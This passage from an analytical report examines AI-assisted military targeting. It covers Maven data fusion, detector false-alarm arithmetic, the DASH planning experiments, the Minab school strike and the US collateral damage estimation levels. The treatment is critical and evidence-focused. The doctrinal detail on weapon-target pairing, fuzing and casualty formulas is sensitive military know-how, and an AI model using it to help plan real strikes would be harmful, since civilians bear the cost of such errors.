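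Gathering the data was laborious, since an analyst might have had to consult several disconnected systems or even collect printouts from terminals in different places. In the launcher example, one system holds a moving dot from a surveillance aircraft's radar, another an intercepted radio signal, and a third a satellite picture from that afternoon. Before anyone can judge whether all three come from the same vehicle, someone has to obtain them and put their times and coordinates into the same form. Software that places them on one map does this for every object at once, without needing to recognize a truck.

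Maven combines both functions, which makes their effects hard to separate. The version at US Central Command, the headquarters for the Middle East, drew on 179 data sources in 2024. When an officer says that Maven made targeting faster, the cause may be the yellow boxes or just not having to switch between systems. The Modern War Institute, a research center at the West Point military academy, attributes the speed of a Ukrainian drone strike to combining collection, analysis and execution faster than the enemy could react, not to a better sensor.

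*Beyond Targeting* (2026), from the Georgetown University research center CSET, examined how decision-support systems could speed up two processes: resupplying artillery units with ammunition and planning the daily air tasking order. In both cases, CSET found that getting access to data was the main obstacle, more than developing the software. Much of the information existed only at individual units, often in PowerPoint slides or in spreadsheets that each unit had designed for itself.

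Neither case involves finding targets, so CSET's result does not prove that data access limits detection, but an episode in Manson's book suggests that it can. When the Maven team tried to build an algorithm for hunting submarines, it discovered that the hard drives on the Navy's P-8 patrol planes were wiped after every mission. The drives had held the data the algorithm needed to learn from, and the Navy resisted before handing it over.

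### The launcher destroyed in 18 minutes

The Spectator's *Accelerating the ‘kill chain’* (2026), another review of Manson's book, reports that a Russian missile launcher in Ukraine was destroyed 18 minutes after someone spotted it. Manson gave the same time in an interview with KVCR, saying that the United States identified a target and the Ukrainians hit it 18 minutes later. Manson had just been talking about launchers but did not say that this target was one.

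The 18 minutes began once the Americans had identified the target. By then, a sensor had covered the area, the data had arrived, and a person or a program had recognized the object, so most of the time that image recognition could have saved came earlier. During the 18 minutes, the Americans had to pass on the location, the Ukrainians had to decide whether to attack, and a weapon had to reach the target.

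Americans sometimes handed over coordinates through the messaging app Signal, and sometimes printed them out and delivered them by hand. They called each package a "point of interest" to avoid the word "target", which might suggest that the United States had entered the war. A package often contained an elevation, a time stamp and a slightly imprecise location, according to *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026).

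Manson attributes part of the growing speed to trust. Some vehicles looked like ordinary trucks in the Ukrainians' data, but the Americans could tell from their own data that they were mobile launchers and urged the Ukrainians to fire. Combining sources may well have saved time here by identifying the vehicles. But without the time for a comparable strike before Maven, nobody can calculate how much of the improvement came from AI. The quick strikes in Kosovo and Afghanistan came long before Maven, though they were timed from different points.

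Manson also told Bateman that the time between the Americans finding something and the Ukrainians acting on it sometimes fell to seconds. That interval appears to end when the Ukrainians launch a weapon, so it excludes the weapon's flight time.

### Following a target that moves

Tracking software predicts where a vehicle will be in the next video frame and looks for a matching object nearby. When something blocks the view, the area to search grows quickly. A truck traveling at 40 kilometers an hour covers 111 meters in ten seconds, so after that long the software has to search a circle of about four hectares. It will probably find the truck again on an empty road, but in city traffic it may attach the truck's label to a different vehicle.

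A truck could travel 64 kilometers in any direction between satellite passes 96 minutes apart. A satellite can show that the truck has left, and perhaps its tracks, but following it requires a drone or an aircraft that can stay overhead.

Recent American work on tracking has concentrated on ships. The Maven team collected large amounts of imagery of Chinese vessels for use in sea and air drones, and in 2025 it showed the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff that its algorithms could sometimes recognize a Chinese destroyer. Tracking a ship continuously proved harder. Manson told Hendrix that on a small drone boat, ocean spray on the lens could interrupt the track. The team also struggled to get its algorithms onto drones from different manufacturers, some of which preferred their own software.

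The results in Ukraine look better, but they concern a different task. David writes in *Command & Deploy* that by 2023, upgrades to Maven were helping the Ukrainians identify mobile missile launchers and air defense radars. A Ukrainian officer described the impact in those months as "huge". Identifying a launcher helps most if it stays in place long enough to be hit, because if it moves, a sensor still has to follow it.

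### When the enemy hides, deceives or jams

Faster analysis of sensor data helps only when the sensor has recorded some trace of the target. *Time-Critical Targeting* (Marzolf 2004) reports that the US-led coalition devoted more than 4,700 sorties to Iraq's mobile Scud launchers in the 1991 Gulf War, and that postwar intelligence found no proof that they had destroyed any. In Kosovo, General Wesley Clark, who commanded the operation, found that the available surveillance could not establish what was inside buildings or under camouflage nets, so those potential targets were not bombed. Applying an algorithm to the same images would not have revealed what was under the nets.

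Software can sometimes spot a partly concealed target that people miss. During a live raid, a Maven algorithm detected someone hiding in the bushes whom none of the human screeners had noticed, although the person was visible in the video. A different kind of sensor can also detect what a camera misses. Ukraine gained access to a radar satellite in 2022, and its defense minister at the time said that in the first month the new images revealed more than 60 pieces of Russian equipment hidden in forests, according to Euromaidan Press. The reported count came without an estimate of how much other equipment stayed hidden. Marzolf had argued two decades earlier that forces need several types of sensor because no single one detects reliably in all conditions.

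Decoys exploit the speed of the system. When Soviet bombers attacked Helsinki in February 1944, the Finns kept the city dark and lit fires outside it. Only a few hundred of some 16,500 bombs fell on the city, according to Small Wars Journal's *Stars and Signals* (2026). Anti-aircraft fire also disrupted the raid, so the decoy fires deserve only part of the credit.

Software that identifies launchers by their shape will label a good dummy as a launcher just as quickly. If the enemy builds two convincing dummies for every real launcher, three cases an hour become nine, and the officer in the queueing example, who can handle only six, falls further behind every hour. Analysts would have to rule out the dummies first, perhaps by looking for engine heat or radio signals, which takes more sensors and time.

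Jamming can cut the radio link between a drone and its operator, and the picture then never arrives, however fast the software at the other end is. Some Ukrainian drones trail a fiber-optic cable for this reason. Running the recognition software on the drone helps when the link is weak, because sending a label and a coordinate takes a tiny fraction of the capacity that live video needs. If the link is lost completely, onboard recognition helps only if the drone also has permission to act alone.

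One advantage of training Maven's algorithms on satellite images is that satellites are harder to shoot down or jam than drones, but they are still a weak point. An enemy that blocked them would bring back long delays in getting and moving pictures, and faster image recognition could not make up for those delays. Maven can also take in data from ground-based radar, so *When the orbital layer is the kill chain* (2026), an opinion article in The Space Review, overstates the problem when it argues that Maven would have nothing to process without satellites for imagery, communications and positioning.

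## Positive identification

Positive identification (PID) is the finding that a target is lawful. Much of the work of identifying a target remains after recognition software labels a truck as a launcher. PID rests on several narrower judgments, and AI helps with some of them far more than with others.

Detection means noticing that something is there, such as a dot on a radar screen or a patch of pixels that differs from the field around it. Classification means deciding what kind of thing it is, for example a missile launcher rather than a timber lorry. The staff then have to work out whose it is. Russia and Ukraine both use rocket launchers of Soviet design, so even a classifier that never confused a launcher with a lorry could lead Ukrainian gunners to target their own side.

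Someone must also judge whether an attack would be lawful, which can depend on facts that an object's shape doesn't reveal. Under the law of war, a building can be a military objective because of how it is used. A barracks that becomes a school loses that status even if it looks the same from above.

Recognition software detects and classifies objects, often in seconds. Establishing who a truck belongs to usually takes other evidence, such as radio signals, the route it took or the reported positions of friendly units. To judge whether an object is a lawful target, people need evidence about how the enemy uses it.

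### How certain the staff must be

The US military usually defines positive identification as "reasonable certainty" that a target is a legitimate military target. The rules card that US ground troops carried into Iraq in 2003 used this definition, and the Joint Chiefs of Staff have used nearly the same words in their instruction on collateral damage. Under the Pentagon's Law of War Manual, as revised in July 2023, commanders must presume that people and objects are protected from attack unless the available information indicates that they are military objectives. Presidents and commanders can require greater certainty for a particular operation. In 2013 the Obama administration required "near certainty" that the target was present, and that no civilians would die, before drone strikes outside active war zones.

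None of these standards specifies a percentage. *It's About Time* (Benitez, 2017) quotes doctrine for the "fix" step that also gives no percentage and requires staff to have data "with sufficient fidelity to permit engagement". Two officers can disagree about whether the same evidence is enough. A high score from recognition software does not settle the matter, because the score reflects only what the object looks like.

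Some evidence accumulates only with time. Suppose analysts think a farmhouse is equally likely to be a family's home or an empty building that soldiers use. If a family lives there, someone steps outside about once every two hours, at random times. Ten minutes of video of a family's home would show nobody 92 percent of the time, so seeing nobody for ten minutes lowers the chance that a family lives there only from 50 percent to 48 percent. Seeing nobody for six hours would lower it to about 5 percent.

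Software can go through those ten minutes of video in a second, but it can't get six hours of observation from them. If a drone happened to film the house last week, software can save time by searching that recording at once. The time of day also matters, because six hours of video starting at midnight would prove little about whether a family was asleep inside.

Long observation can still end in a mistake. In August 2021, a US drone crew in Kabul followed a white car for about eight hours and mistook its stops for preparations for an attack. The driver worked for an aid organization, and the strike killed 10 civilians, seven of them children (Crootof 2026). Watching helps only when the crew sees something more likely under one explanation than the other, and an aid worker and a bomber might both load containers into a car.

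### How much checking a detector creates

Suppose a region has 10,000 vehicles and 100 of them are missile launchers. A detector catches 90 percent of the launchers and wrongly flags 2 percent of everything else. It produces 90 true alerts and 198 false ones. The detector classifies about 98 percent of the vehicles correctly, yet fewer than a third of its alerts are correct, because other vehicles outnumber launchers 99 to one.

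If an analyst needs five minutes to check each alert, the 288 alerts take 24 hours of work. Twelve analysts could finish in two hours, and an alert at a random place in their queue would wait about an hour on average. If launchers stay exposed for only an hour, about half would be gone before an analyst checked their alerts.

The detector still saves an enormous amount of labor. Checking all 10,000 vehicles at the same speed would take 833 hours. But ten launchers never reach an analyst, and how much work remains depends on details that a single accuracy figure hides:

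| Case | True alerts | False alerts | Share that are launchers | Hours of checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original detector | 90 | 198 | 31% | 24 |
| Catches 99 percent of launchers | 99 | 198 | 33% | 25 |
| Flags 0.2 percent of other vehicles | 90 | 20 | 82% | 9 |
| Only 10 launchers in the region | 9 | 200 | 4% | 17 |
| A second, independent sensor must agree | 81 | 4 | 95% | 7 |

Reducing false alarms saves analysts the most time, while detecting more launchers adds slightly to their work. The same detector's alerts also become less reliable as a campaign succeeds and fewer launchers remain. When only ten are left, 96 percent of its alerts are wrong.

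Requiring confirmation from a second sensor removes nearly all the false alerts but raises the number of missed launchers from 10 to 19. The calculation treats the two sensors' errors as unrelated, but a dummy with the right shape and a warm engine might fool both.

Analysts also make mistakes. If they accept one false alert in twenty, about ten harmless vehicles end up on the target list. They may accept more if they have come to trust the software, a tendency known as automation bias.

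### What the published accuracy figures measure

The best-known accuracy figures for Maven come from a 2024 Bloomberg report. In tests, Maven correctly identified objects about 60 percent of the time, compared with 84 percent for analysts working with the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps, according to *U.S. Deploys AI-Assisted Targeting*, a summary of Bloomberg's reporting. Livingstone (2026), in *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push*, attributes the numbers to Pentagon data and adds that Maven's rate fell below 30 percent in bad weather or poor visibility.

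Livingstone still relied on the 2024 figures in March 2026, which suggests that the Pentagon had released no newer comparison. AI has advanced a great deal since those tests, so they are weak evidence of how well Maven recognizes objects today.

The figures were hard to interpret even when they were new. They appear to measure how often Maven gave a real piece of equipment the right label. If so, they don't measure how often it labeled a harmless object as a target, which matters more to civilians and to the analysts who check the alerts.

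A less accurate detector can still be useful. If the software detected 60 percent of the launchers in the invented region, with the same 2 percent false-alarm rate, it would produce 258 alerts, which would take analysts 21.5 hours to check. If they recognized 84 percent of the launchers among those alerts, they would find 50. Without software, they would find 84 but need 833 hours. A commander would probably accept finding fewer launchers if they were going to fire within the day, but would have less reason to when compiling a list of fixed sites months before a war.

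Test results also may not hold against an enemy who is hiding. Matviyuk, a Ukrainian drone developer, said automatic targeting captures fewer than half of the targets because they are all camouflaged.

All of these numbers are about recognizing objects. They don't measure how often the staff are right about who is inside a building or what it is used for, which were the judgments at issue in Baghdad in 2003 and Minab in 2026.

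### Baghdad, 7 April 2003

At about 2 p.m. on 7 April 2003, US forces received a report that Saddam Hussein was in a Baghdad neighborhood. At 2:48 p.m. they rerouted a B-1 bomber, and by 3 p.m. there was a large crater at the target, according to Benitez, a US Air Force officer. About 48 of the 60 minutes passed before they rerouted the bomber. Benitez does not say how that time was spent, but it may have gone to checking the report, getting approval or finding an aircraft.

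Saddam survived, and US troops captured him that December. In *Off Target*, its 2003 investigation of the war, Human Rights Watch estimated that the strike killed 18 civilians. The intelligence reportedly came from an intercepted satellite phone call. Human Rights Watch found that US forces could locate such a phone only to within about 100 meters, a circle of roughly three hectares that can include dozens of homes in a city. It also found that all 50 acknowledged strikes on Iraqi leaders failed to kill the intended person, and it blamed the method of locating the leaders more than the weapons, which were precise.

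If Saddam was in the building at 2 p.m. and left before the bombs fell, a strike within ten minutes might have killed him, probably along with the neighbors. If he was never there, a faster kill chain would only have killed the same civilians earlier. More time for checking might have shown whether he was there, at the risk of letting him get away.

Benitez presents the hour as an achievement that people within days considered worthy of a medal, and that had since become routine. That is fair as a measure of latency, but the time taken does not indicate whether the target was in the building.

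### The school at Minab, 28 February 2026

On the first day of the US-Israeli war against Iran, Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in the southern city of Minab. A UN fact-finding mission reported 157 dead, 123 of them children, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Other counts are as high as 175.

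The mission, a group of independent experts appointed by the UN Human Rights Council, published the most detailed official findings in September 2026. It found reasonable grounds to believe that US forces carried out the attack. It concluded that the school building was the intended point of impact and ruled out a stray missile or spillover from an attack on the neighboring Revolutionary Guard compound, according to Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*.

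The mission found no evidence that the school was in military use and considered it clearly identifiable as civilian. According to AsiaOne's *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran* (2026), the mission concluded that US forces had relied on intelligence placing a senior Iranian commander at the site and had not adequately verified it. The mission judged this to be recklessness, "beyond mere negligence" (quoted in Anzalone, *UN Report*, 2026), and classified the strike as an indiscriminate attack, which is a war crime.

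"Reasonable grounds to believe" is a lower standard than a criminal court needs to convict, and the report is not legally binding. The White House and the State Department rejected it.

The American inquiry is known only through press reports. In March, officials told reporters that a preliminary investigation pointed to a US strike and that outdated information about the target was the probable cause. Just Security traces the error to the Defense Intelligence Agency's old classification of the site. The Pentagon then opened a formal investigation but had not published any findings by late October.

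Satellite pictures show that the information must have been years out of date. The school had once been part of an Iranian naval base, but a wall had separated it from the base since 2015, and it had its own entrances by early 2016, according to an imagery analysis reported by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). In 2019 an American analyst noticed the changes and recorded them in a software tool not linked to the official target database. People reviewed the building several times afterwards, but nobody updated the database, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which draws on reporting by the Los Angeles Times.

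The Decoder also cites a New York Times report that the imagery used was seven years old. If both accounts are right, the wall and the entrances were already visible in that imagery. Newer pictures would have helped, but someone would still have had to look at the site without assuming the label was correct.

Haste on the day of the strike is an unlikely source of the school's wrong label. Former military officials told Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, that the compound would have been a deliberate target, taken from a list the United States had compiled over decades, and that reviewers would have looked at it again in the 24 to 48 hours before the strike. On that account, the military had about ten years to notice that part of a naval base had become a school, though haste may still have made it miss the last opportunity.

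The UN mission's finding about a commander makes the case harder to interpret. A report that someone is in a building goes out of date quickly and can pressure staff to act. The report may have raised the priority of a building that was already listed, but it is unclear from the public accounts how the report and the old label were related.

The claims about AI's role are still allegations. People involved in the Pentagon's internal review told Bloomberg that military records still labeled the site as a Revolutionary Guard facility and that the Maven Smart System included it among the sites recommended for attack on the first day. According to EconoTimes's summary of their account, some staff at US Central Command trusted Maven's recommendations too much, and specialists in civilian harm never assessed the site. Bloomberg did not report that the software ordered or carried out the attack.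 The Decoder reports that Anthropic's Claude, a language model built into Maven, suggested about 1,000 targets that day, but this does not establish that it suggested this site.

Albergotti's sources blamed people, not AI. Both accounts could be true, since people could have left a wrong label in the records and software could have carried it onto the day's list. Opinio Juris' *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (2026) argues similarly that AI did not necessarily create the faulty intelligence, but moved it into operational decisions faster and left fewer opportunities to verify it. The claim about lost opportunities is harder to establish because it requires knowing how long anyone spent on this target and what they would have checked with more time. The Pentagon has not released that information.

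David Petraeus, a retired general who once headed Central Command, said in October that he believed a human made the final decision. Even if he is right, the person may have approved the recommendation without checking it.

### Using software to find the schools

Albergotti argues that AI would probably not have made the Minab error. A program can compare old and new satellite pictures pixel by pixel and detect a new wall, and an internet search would have revealed the school. Reuters found it in Iranian business listings.

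Maven already outlines schools, hospitals and other no-strike zones in blue on its map. The outlines depend on the accuracy of the underlying records, so a school listed as a naval facility would get no blue outline. Catching the error requires software that looks for evidence that the record is wrong.

Such a check could take little of an analyst's time. Suppose a list has 1,000 fixed sites, ten of which are actually civilian. A program that catches 90 percent of the civilian sites and wrongly flags 2 percent of the rest would miss one civilian site and raise about 29 alerts, nine of them correct. At five minutes each, an analyst could review them all in about two and a half hours. A false alarm would take five minutes to dismiss, and the valid target would stay on the list. Because buildings stay in place, the analyst could review the alerts days before any missile launch, so the check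 need not delay a strike.

Combining sources can help in the same way the second sensor did in the invented region. The method that helped the Americans spot launchers among ordinary-looking trucks in Ukraine could also show that an apparent launcher is an ordinary truck. In the Iran campaign, Maven combined radar signals, satellite and drone imagery and electronic communications, according to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*. But the sources have to be independent. Ten displays copying one database entry contain no more evidence than the entry itself. For Minab, the independent evidence was in the tool that nobody had linked to the target database, and linking it would have required no image recognition.

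Summers (2026) argues in *The AI-Assisted Strategic Own Goal in the Kill Chain* that allied governments should make sure the technology that speeds up targeting also improves oversight. One way would be to have software compare the images of every site on the list, without waiting for a reviewer to ask. According to Albergotti's sources, reviewers commonly ask for the comparison after they notice an anomaly, and it is unclear whether anyone asked in this case. A reviewer who trusts an outdated label has little reason to ask. Even with automatic comparison, someone would still have to correct the database, which nobody did after the analyst noticed the changes in 2019.

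## Choosing a weapon and estimating civilian harm

Once the staff have identified the launcher as a lawful target, they must choose a weapon and an aircraft, measure the target's coordinates, keep friendly aircraft out of the weapon's path and estimate how many civilians the strike would harm. In the invented one-hour strike, choosing the weapon and estimating the damage together took five minutes. Real staffs can take longer. In US Air Force experiments in 2025, people needed more than 15 minutes to plan attacks that software planned in seconds.

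Much of this work is looking things up and calculating, which computers do well. But estimating civilian harm also requires someone to find out who is near the target.

### Matching the target to a weapon and an aircraft

A truck that carries a missile has thin metal sides, so a small warhead can wreck it. Destroying a bunker takes a heavy bomb with a fuze that delays the explosion until the bomb is underground. Once planners know what kind of warhead would work, they look for an aircraft that carries one and can reach the target. The weather matters too, because some weapons cannot find their target through cloud.

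Twelve aircraft, three kinds of weapon, two fuze settings and eight directions of attack give 576 ways to hit one truck. A planner in a hurry compares a few of them, while software can score them all almost instantly if it has current data on each aircraft's location, weapons and remaining fuel. The Maven Smart System lets staff plan strikes by clicking and dragging in one program. Albergotti writes that this condenses hours or days of work into minutes, but gives no measurements.

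### The DASH experiments

The Air Force published measurements from a 2025 series of experiments called the Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH). DASH-2, held in Las Vegas that summer, tested how crews match weapons to targets. Henley reports in an official account, *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy*, that six company teams and one Air Force team first watched crews do this without software. The teams then built tools for the task, and the Air Force compared crews working with and without them.

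Major General Robert Claude said in Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) that staff using traditional methods produced three plans in about 16 minutes, while the software produced ten in about eight seconds. Breaking Defense calculated that the software was 400 times faster, measured in plans per minute. The wait for a set of plans fell by a factor of 120, from about 16 minutes to about eight seconds.

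Neither figure includes checking, and some of the software's plans would not have worked, though Claude said the errors were subtle. In an example from Claude in The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, the software proposed a weapon with an infrared sensor without accounting for cloudy weather. The developers had only two weeks to build their tools, which Claude said was not enough time to add all the necessary checks.

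Henley gives a more favorable account, reporting that the software was about as accurate as people and that, in one case, a single change to the algorithm would have raised the share of valid recommendations from 70 percent to more than 90 percent. The two accounts are compatible if the staff's own plans also contained errors, but neither includes the staff's error rate.

The time needed for checking depends on whether the commander wants every plan checked or just one that works. If an experienced officer needs two minutes per plan, checking all ten of the software's plans takes 20 minutes, longer than the staff needed to write three by hand. An officer who stops at the first sound plan finishes in about three minutes on average if 70 percent of the plans work. If that officer mistakes one in ten flawed plans for sound ones, about 4 percent of the accepted plans won't work.

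When software generates more options, how it ranks them matters more. Two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 options for about 20 problems in an hour, or roughly 300 per problem. An officer who spent two minutes on each option would need ten hours to check those for one problem, so in practice the officer would see only the ones the software ranked highest. A mistake in the ranking could hide a better option without anyone noticing.

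In DASH-3, in September 2025, crews from the United States, Canada and Britain had the broader task of drawing up courses of action, which are sequences of steps for solving a military problem. Some problems involved airstrikes, while others involved moving aircraft from a damaged base or protecting a disabled ship. According to Henley, in *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, people took about 19 minutes, and 48 percent of their options were viable and tactically valid. The machines were up to 90 percent faster, and 97 percent of the best system's options met the same standard. Henley doesn't say whether the fastest system was also the most accurate.

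The Air Force judged which plans were viable, according to Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment*, and it also ran the program for which it wanted the tools. The published accounts omit the scoring criteria and whether the judges knew which plans came from a machine.

The 48 percent probably understates what an experienced staff can do with familiar problems. Colonel John Ohlund, who led the program, told Breaking Defense that the scenario deliberately took people outside their normal training and put them under stress. One participant was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. Everyone received about 20 pages of briefing documents, which people often forgot or misremembered.

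The 97 percent figure also depended on human preparation. The company behind the best system had cleaned up every spreadsheet in the briefing package and converted the text into a form its software could use. If the company did this before the timing began, the comparison leaves out that work, which a wartime staff would have to repeat whenever the data changed.

DASH-3 also did little to test for the kind of error Claude described after DASH-2. The simulation could not fully model weather, so organizers announced effects such as airfield closures and delays by hand. A system could therefore score 97 percent even if it could not identify which weapons fail in cloud.

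In the Air Force program's framework, generating courses of action is one of 13 steps toward a plan that units can carry out. If all 13 steps took equal time, generating courses of action instantly would shorten the process by about 8 percent. Ohlund said none of the tools was ready for operational use. One participant considered some of the machine's plans "about 80% solutions", good enough to start from.

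If software saves 16 minutes of planning, the officer with engagement authority gets the request 16 minutes sooner but still has to consider it, and may have other requests waiting. In the one-hour strike, instant planning would save no more than the five minutes allotted to it, unless the software also found an aircraft closer to the target.

### Measuring coordinates and clearing the sky

Mensuration, the precise measurement of a target's coordinates, matters because even an accurate guided weapon can miss if the coordinates are wrong. The US military combines the weapon's error, which is the radius around the aim point within which 90 percent of weapons land, with the error in the target's measured position, also stated as a 90 percent radius. The total error is the square root of the sum of their squares.

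Suppose a weapon is accurate to 5 meters but the launcher's coordinates are accurate only to 30 meters. The total error is about 30.4 meters. A weapon accurate to 1 meter would only reduce the total to 30.0 meters, but measuring the coordinates to within 5 meters would reduce it to 7.1. A specialist gets such coordinates from overlapping images taken at different angles, which also show the height of the ground. Matching programs such as GRIDLOCK, from the 2004 experiment, can do this in seconds if they have a good reference image.

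If the truck drives off, the weapon has to follow it, for example by homing on a laser that a drone keeps pointed at the truck. Precision also doesn't help when the staff have chosen the wrong building. The missiles that hit the school at Minab, for example, apparently went where the planners aimed them.

While specialists measure the target's position, others must make sure the weapon won't hit a friendly aircraft on its way down. Software can compare the weapon's path with every recorded flight route at once. Someone still has to contact any aircraft in the way and confirm it has moved. A jet flying at 800 kilometers an hour needs 45 seconds to fly 10 kilometers.

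### Five levels of estimating the damage

The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology* (2015) sets out the US procedure for collateral damage estimation. The military has since replaced this version. The Joint Targeting School's *Collateral Damage Estimation Qualification Course Syllabus* (2026) cites a July 2024 edition but still includes the same five levels, though other details may have changed.

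Most of the method depends on a distance called the collateral effects radius. Weapons experts calculate it for each warhead from test data, combat observations and computer models, and add an allowance for aiming error. An analyst marks this distance around the aim point or the outline of the target. If the area contains no civilian objects and the target raises no other concern, the estimate is "low" and the analysis can stop. Otherwise the analyst goes on to the next level, where tighter restrictions on the weapon allow a smaller danger area.

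The Joint Chiefs of Staff call level 1 the most important and complex step. The analyst confirms that others have positively identified the target and that the rules of engagement allow an attack. The analyst also outlines the target on an image and finds out whether civilians use it too. The analyst then checks a danger area, big enough for almost any US conventional weapon, for homes, schools, human shields and industrial plants that could release poison. If the imagery is more than 90 days old, the analyst must tell the commander about the added risk. A launcher alone in the desert would normally get a "low" estimate at this level, which leaves the staff free to use almost any weapon.

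If a farmhouse stands within that area, the analyst moves to level 2 and considers only guided weapons. The analyst uses the radius of the largest guided weapon, because nobody has to choose a particular warhead yet. The data are mostly the same as before, plus individual aim points if the staff have selected them.

Level 3 requires a specific warhead and fuze. For unguided bombs and artillery, which skip level 2, it also requires a specific aircraft or gun. The analyst measures the distance to the nearest civilian object and compares it with the radius for that combination. At the first three levels, an unprotected person standing in the open beyond the radius has less than a 10 percent chance of a serious wound. Even with a "low" estimate, then, the blast could be expected to seriously wound about one of a dozen people standing just outside the radius.

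Level 4 is for civilians who are indoors. The staff must normally choose a fuze that sets off the bomb underground or inside the target, where soil or walls absorb most of the fragments. The radius now marks the distance at which the blast causes less than 1 percent structural damage. It varies with the type of building, so analysts need to know how the neighboring houses were built. The Joint Chiefs of Staff say that finding this out is time consuming and requires a lot of intelligence. An analyst who cannot tell may enter "unknown" and use an average value.

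At level 5, the analyst estimates how many people the strike would kill or injure. The calculation for each building or open area is:

casualties = (affected floor area in square feet / 1,000) × people per 1,000 square feet × casualty factor

The casualty factor is either 1 or 0.25. For an ordinary building hit by blast, it is 1 if any part of the building lies in the inner half of the weapon's radius and 0.25 if the building lies only in the outer half. Analysts estimate the number of people from a table of typical densities for homes, shops, schools and other places, with separate values for day, night and special events. They may replace these values with better intelligence about a particular building.

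Suppose an apartment building near the launcher has four floors, each 100 by 50 feet, and a quarter of its 20,000 square feet lies within the radius. If the table lists six people per 1,000 square feet at night, those 5,000 square feet hold 30 people. The analyst multiplies 30 by 0.25, because only the outer half of the radius reaches the building, and rounds the result of 7.5 up to eight. With two people per 1,000 square feet by day, the estimate is three.

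Under the 2015 version, the analyst compares these estimates with a cut-off in the rules of engagement. With a cut-off of five, the analyst would mark the launcher "day attack only". If one corner of the building reached the inner half of the radius, the estimates would rise to 30 at night and 10 by day. Both exceed the cut-off, so the strike would need approval from the Secretary of Defense or the President unless they had delegated that power. Moving the aim point a few meters could therefore change whether the decision is made in an operations center or in Washington.

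Some strikes go to a higher level for approval even when the estimate is low, for instance if the blast could cross a border or release toxic chemicals. The military dropped the casualty cut-off from its doctrine in 2018, so commanders may now set thresholds differently. Sarah Holewinski of Human Rights Watch argued in Defense Daily that a cut-off forces commanders to discuss how many civilian casualties are acceptable before a campaign begins.

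### What software can calculate

The five levels combine simple geometry with facts that somebody has to collect:

| Question | Calculated from stored data | Observed or confirmed |
|---|---|---|
| How far do the effects reach? | The radius for each warhead and fuze | Whether the ground resembles the test sites |
| Which buildings are in range? | Every building on the map | Tents and new houses |
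| How strong are the buildings? | The blast distance for each type | The type, if nobody has recorded it |
| How many people are inside? | Floor area times usual density | Who is there now |
| Who is passing by? | Nothing | Cars and pedestrians |

Software can do the work in the middle column in well under a second. Image recognition could also help with the last column, by identifying tents or estimating from a wall's appearance how it was built. It can't detect people in a basement, and the 2015 method excludes passers-by unless staff have specific information about them.

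Fast calculation could reduce harm by letting planners compare more options. A bomb that explodes underground throws fewer fragments but more debris from its crater. One that bursts in the air does less damage to buildings but is more dangerous to anyone outdoors. Walls can shield people, and changing the direction of attack can send most fragments away from people. For the launcher and the apartment building, an analyst working by hand might try three combinations of aim point, fuze and direction, while a program could try every combination and show the planner which ones would destroy the launcher with the least expected harm.

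Staff can also do much of the work before a target appears. For a moving target such as a truck, the 2015 method lets analysts draw the weapon's radius around buildings along a likely route. The estimate for that level is low if the truck is outside all of those areas when the weapon explodes. Software could map a whole region this way the day before. During the strike, staff would need a long enough stretch of road outside those areas, since a truck at 40 kilometers an hour covers more than 300 meters while a weapon falls for 30 seconds. Someone would also have to check for people who had arrived since the software made the map.

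### Existing tools for automatic estimates

Automated estimation of civilian harm is older than the current generation of AI. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology* (2009) authorized two programs for it. Defense Daily reported that by 2019 the US military had made a newer tool, the Digital Precision Strike Suite Collateral Damage Estimation software, or DCiDE, mandatory for explosive weapons. US Central Command told Defense Daily that such systems need direct input from trained analysts to produce an estimate.

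The Joint Targeting School still trains people to do the work themselves, according to its 2026 syllabus. The course lasts five days, and students spend three hours on level 5. After the exams, they get a one-hour introduction to automated estimation, which they don't need to pass. The syllabus lists DCiDE among the course materials and does not mention AI.

Under the exam rules, students have 105 minutes for the practical test if they use a calculator and 90 minutes, about 14 percent less, if they use an electronic format or worksheet. Most of the time presumably goes to reading images, measuring distances and choosing the right table, so speeding up the formula alone would evidently not make the estimate instant. The exam is only limited evidence of how much time automatic arithmetic saves, because its time limits don't measure work in an operations center and a program like DCiDE may take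 over more of the task than an electronic worksheet does.

Tools to help with the observations would be more valuable, but the Pentagon has not published results showing that AI makes the official estimate faster or more accurate.

### Is the estimate a delay to remove?

Engineers have good reasons to speed up the estimate. When an analyst multiplies floor areas by hand while a launcher prepares to fire, the delay protects no one. Certified analysts can become a bottleneck, like the dynamic targeting officer in Lo and Au's model. Estimates also go out of date as people come home or leave for work while staff deliberate. The Joint Chiefs of Staff say the method should not be the sole reason to delay fire on a lawful military target.

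The method already has faster options. In urgent cases, an observer on the ground or an aircrew can make a "field" estimate and report it by voice. The Joint Chiefs of Staff call this a degraded form of the procedure that can increase risk. Commanders need no formal estimate for tank cannon, or for aircraft guns and small rockets up to 105 millimeters, but they must still apply the law of war.

Simple cases are quick under the normal procedure too, because the analyst stops at the first level that gives a "low" result. Suppose 80 of 100 targets stand in open desert and take a minute each, while 20 stand near civilian homes and take 30 minutes each. The targets near homes take 600 of the 680 minutes, or 88 percent. If a commander ordered the staff to halve the average time, they would have to save 340 minutes. At most 80 of those could come from the desert targets, so at least 260 would have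 to come from the targets near homes.

The risk to civilians depends partly on how the staff save those minutes. Measuring distances automatically could save some without adding to that risk. Skipping a drone's second look at a courtyard would also save time, but the analyst would know less about who was there. Some delays are an intended result of the estimate. If software marks a target "day attack only" at nightfall, the strike has to wait until morning, even if the software took only a hundredth of a second.

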